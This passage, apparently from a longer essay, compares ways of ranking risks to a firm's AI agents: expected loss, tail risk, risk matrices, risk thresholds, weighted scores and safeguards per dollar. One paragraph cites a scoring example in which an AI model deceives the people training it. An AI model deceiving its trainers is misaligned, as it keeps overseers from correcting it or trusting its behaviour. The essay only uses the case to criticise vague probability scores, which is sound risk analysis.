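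He suggested a practical test, using the example of rules on how close to an earthquake fault people may build. Planners first set a safe distance by considering earthquakes that happen at least once a century. They then repeat this for once in a thousand years, once in ten thousand, and so on. If the distance soon stops changing, the tail matters little. If it changes for a while and then settles, the tail matters but ordinary analysis still works. The dismal theorem applies only if the distance never settles.

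A separate study, *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011), put fat-tailed distributions into a model of climate and the economy and found something like the middle case. Its estimates depended strongly on the tail, but the weight given to future generations could still matter. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), the published version of his reply, Nordhaus found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis should apply.

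Neither economist's position supports ignoring threat B. The firm can apply the earthquake test by adding rarer and larger versions of B to its register and checking whether its choice of safeguards changes. A firm's choice will usually stop changing as it adds more extreme versions, because its number of customers limits the damage. A company that develops the underlying models has less reason to expect its choice to stop changing.

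### How a risk matrix can do worse than chance

Many firms avoid these calculations by using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each threat goes in a cell, and the cell's colour shows the threat's priority. In 2008, the risk analyst Cox showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that a matrix can be worse than random guessing.

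A simple risk matrix might rate likelihood as high above 50% and loss as high above $50 million. A threat would be red if both are high, green if both are low, and amber otherwise.

| Threat | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent but small | 65% | $10 million | Amber | $6.5 million |
| Middling | 37% | $38 million | Green | $14.1 million |
| Rare but large | 10% | $65 million | Amber | $6.5 million |

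The middling threat gets the lowest priority although its expected loss is more than twice that of either of the others. If likelihood falls steadily as loss rises in the same way across all the threats, each green threat has a higher expected loss than each amber one. The matrix then puts every pair of differently coloured threats in the wrong order, which is worse than ordering them at random, since that would get half the pairs right.

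The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in its account of Cox's proof that the problem arises when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. This is often true of threats to AI agents, including A and B. Small errors are common and disasters are rare, partly because firms fix anything that often causes disasters.

Scoring methods can also give catastrophic threats high scores without good reason. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) illustrates a method that ranks failures by severity and probability, using the example of an AI model that deceives the people training it. In the example, the severity is "catastrophic" and the occurrence is "low but non-zero", which gives a score of "extreme". But "low but non-zero" could mean 1 in 20 or 1 in a billion, and the expected loss would differ by a factor of 50 million. The conclusion may well be right, but multiplying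 severity by such a vague probability does not support it.

### The case for each ranking

Expected loss counts every kind of harm, including the small harms that make up most of what people suffer. Analysts can add the expected losses of separate scenarios even when the scenarios are related. They can also draw on real data. After five years of threat A, the firm would have about 100 incidents and could estimate their frequency to within roughly 10%.

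Its weakness is ruin. Averages are a good guide when a firm can make up for a bad year in later ones, but a firm that B destroys has no later years. Over 50 years, the chance that B happens at least once is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If a firm accepted ten independent threats like B because each had a modest expected loss, it would have about a 39% chance of ruin over the same period. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a society, which can't fail and start again the way a firm can.

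Ranking by the tail protects against this, but little evidence supports the probabilities it uses. A century without a catastrophe would have a 90% chance if B's yearly probability were 1 in 1,000 and an 82% chance if it were 1 in 500, so even that record would barely help the firm choose between the two estimates. Conditional value at risk has the same problem. For a threat as rare as B, it equals the expected loss multiplied by 20, so a tenfold error in the probability produces a tenfold error in both.

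Ranking by the tail can also lead the firm to neglect people who are being harmed now. Over the same 50 years, A would cause about 1,000 incidents. If the firm spent its whole safety budget on B, there is a 95% chance that B would not have happened even without the spending, and the money would have done nothing for the shoppers whom A overcharged. Someone who cares equally about every dollar of harm should be uncomfortable with that, though someone who thinks survival comes first may accept it.

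### Whose loss?

Both rankings so far count all losses, whoever bears them. The firm's own losses are very different, because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose it has $50 million and repays customers in full for A's incidents. If B happens, the firm goes bankrupt after paying $50 million, and its customers, their banks and perhaps taxpayers bear the other $4.95 billion.

| Who is counting | Measure | Threat A | Threat B |
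|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Expected loss | $10 million | $5 million |
| Everyone | Conditional value at risk, 95% | $15 million | $100 million |
| The firm alone | Expected loss | $10 million | $50,000 |
| The firm alone | Conditional value at risk, 95% | $15 million | $1 million |

In the firm's own accounts, A ranks first on both measures. Switching from expected loss to tail risk therefore doesn't correct the firm's incentives, because bankruptcy already limits how much it can lose. This is the clearest case for rules imposed from outside the firm. Insurance is a partial alternative, since an insurer can go bankrupt too. To cover all of B, an insurer would have to charge at least $5 million a year, which would bring the loss back into the firm's budget.

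Society has no such limit on its losses. When a developer decides whether to release a model, the difference between its own possible loss and everyone else's could be even larger.

### Four ways to reconcile the rankings

The two rankings matter only if they lead to different decisions. Suppose the firm can spend $3 million a year and has three safeguards to choose from, two of which protect against B. It can't afford both of those.

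| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Effect | Expected loss avoided | Avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster detection of faulty updates | $2 million | Halves A | $5 million | $2.50 |
| A day's delay before release | $1 million | Cuts B's chance by 60% | $3 million | $3.00 |
| An independent rebuild of every package | $3 million | Cuts B's chance by 90% | $4.5 million | $1.50 |

The firm can afford either detection and delay together or the rebuild alone. Detection and delay would leave an expected loss of $7 million and a 1 in 2,500 chance of B. The rebuild would leave an expected loss of $10.5 million and a 1 in 10,000 chance of B.

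#### A cap on catastrophe, then the least expected loss

The firm could set a limit on the chance of disaster, then choose the option with the lowest expected loss among those that meet it. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, it would have to buy the rebuild. The rebuild leaves $3.5 million more expected harm each year than the other option, all of it from A. With a limit of 1 in 2,000, the firm would buy detection and delay.

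Other industries have used limits like this for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

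These examples don't settle which limit an AI company should choose, because the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people varies from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to each danger separately or to all of them together. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch, and later replaced these limits with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If the payment firm applied its limit to each scenario separately, ten unrelated disasters could each fall within it and still add up to about a 1 in 1,000 chance that at least one happens.

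Many industries also use two limits. A risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. If a risk falls between the two, its owner must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. If B fell between the limits, the firm would have to pay for the delay, which costs $1 million and avoids $3 million in losses. The rebuild would cost another $2 million and avoid another $1.5 million. Its cost exceeds its benefit, but not grossly, so a regulator might still insist on it.

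*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends this principle for cases where even a negligible chance of human extinction makes the severity look infinite. The principle helps less than it seems to, because the company still has to choose a finite figure for the harm. If the harm counted as infinite, no safeguard could cost grossly more than it is worth.

The greatest difficulty is that companies can't reliably measure the risk they must limit. A firm that estimates B at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 meets the limit without spending anything, and 20 years without an incident would not prove the estimate wrong. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits create an incentive to produce low estimates. They suggest using outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate each step of a scenario so that nobody can easily influence the overall estimate.

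For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them. A developer would choose an acceptable risk, model how a given ability could lead to harm, work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit, and then test for the ability. The payment firm could do something similar. It could estimate that B stays within the limit as long as reviewers catch 95% of deliberately corrupted packages, and then test the reviewers every month.

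AI developers have mostly adopted the tests without the risk limits behind them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found that no developer explicitly set the total risk it would accept, and argued that regulators should eventually do so through a democratic process. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tried to speed up the use of risk limits, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance fully in numbers. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argued that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons are still too vague to enforce consistently. The EU code also leaves companies to set their own limits.

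Developers often report marginal risk instead, meaning the risk their model adds to an existing baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers use different baselines, so their results are hard to compare. If the baseline includes competitors' models, each company can call its own contribution small because the other models are already dangerous, and the total risk can keep rising.

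A cap protects outsiders at the firm's expense. The rebuild costs the firm $3 million a year and reduces its own expected losses by only $45,000, so the firm would probably not adopt a strict cap voluntarily. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set one. The limits they discuss cover harm to society but not the company's own losses.

#### A weighted mix of average and tail

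The firm could give each threat a single score:

score = (1 − w) × expected loss + w × conditional value at risk

With tail weight w, A scores 10 + 5w and B scores 5 + 95w, in millions of dollars. B ranks above A once w exceeds 1/18, or about 6%. For the safeguards, the same weighting ranks the rebuild first once w exceeds about 13%, so equal weights would lead to buying the rebuild, as would the strict cap.

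A weighted mix of expected loss and tail risk is very sensitive to settings that have no obvious right value. If the firm used the worst 1% of years instead of the worst 5%, a tail weight of only 1% would be enough to rank B first. A mix is still useful for finding how much weight someone would have to give the tail before their decision changed. If that weight is 13%, managers can discuss whether they care that much about the tail.

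A score that combines expected loss and tail risk also depends on whose losses it counts. If it counts only the firm's own losses, threat A scores higher than threat B on both measures, and no weighting can put B first. So a company could publish a high tail weight and still neglect the disasters that would bankrupt it.

#### Separate budgets

The firm could set aside $2 million for everyday losses and $1 million for disasters. It would then buy detection and delay. The teams could use incident records for A and scenario analysis for B, and nobody would have to compare a well-measured frequency with a guess. Shoppers who suffer from A would also know that the firm could not spend all the money on a speculative danger.

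But a fixed split can waste money. With $1.5 million in each budget, the firm could not afford faster detection. It would buy only the delay, leave $2 million unspent and face an expected loss of $12 million, higher than under either earlier plan. It could reduce this problem by letting the teams trade money when one has nothing worthwhile to buy.

The disaster budget mostly benefits people outside the firm, which makes it easy to cut in a bad year. Cutting it saves money immediately and will probably do no visible harm. A regulator or a major customer could require the firm to maintain a minimum budget.

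#### Ranking safeguards instead of threats

The firm could also rank its possible responses instead of the threats. The delay avoids the most harm per dollar spent, at $3.00, followed by detection at $2.50 and the rebuild at $1.50. The firm would buy the first two. The delay ranks first even though B, the threat it addresses, has the lower expected loss, because it is a cheap way to reduce that threat. This fits Nordhaus's point that a danger nobody can reduce should not affect the choice of policy.

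A firm can also use this method to find safeguards that help against several threats. Suppose a system for withdrawing packages quickly costs $1 million and cuts the losses from both A and B by a third. It would avoid $5 million a year, more per dollar than any other option. A firm that worked down a list of threats and bought the best safeguard for each might never consider it. Savings overlap, so the firm should recalculate after each purchase. Once it can withdraw packages quickly, the delay avoids $2 million instead of $3 million.

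Ranking safeguards reduces the disagreement about ruin, since the delay is good value on either measure and both sides can buy it first. Some disagreement remains because someone still has to decide what counts as harm avoided. The rebuild costs $3 million and reduces B's conditional value at risk by $90 million, or $30 per dollar spent, while detection reduces A's by only about $3 per dollar.

The most important assumption here is that the firm counts everyone's losses. If it counted only its own, each dollar spent on the delay would avoid three cents of loss, while each dollar spent on detection would still avoid $2.50, so it would not buy the delay. A register with separate columns for the firm's loss and everyone's loss would show which safeguards the firm has no financial reason to buy, and a regulator could start with those.
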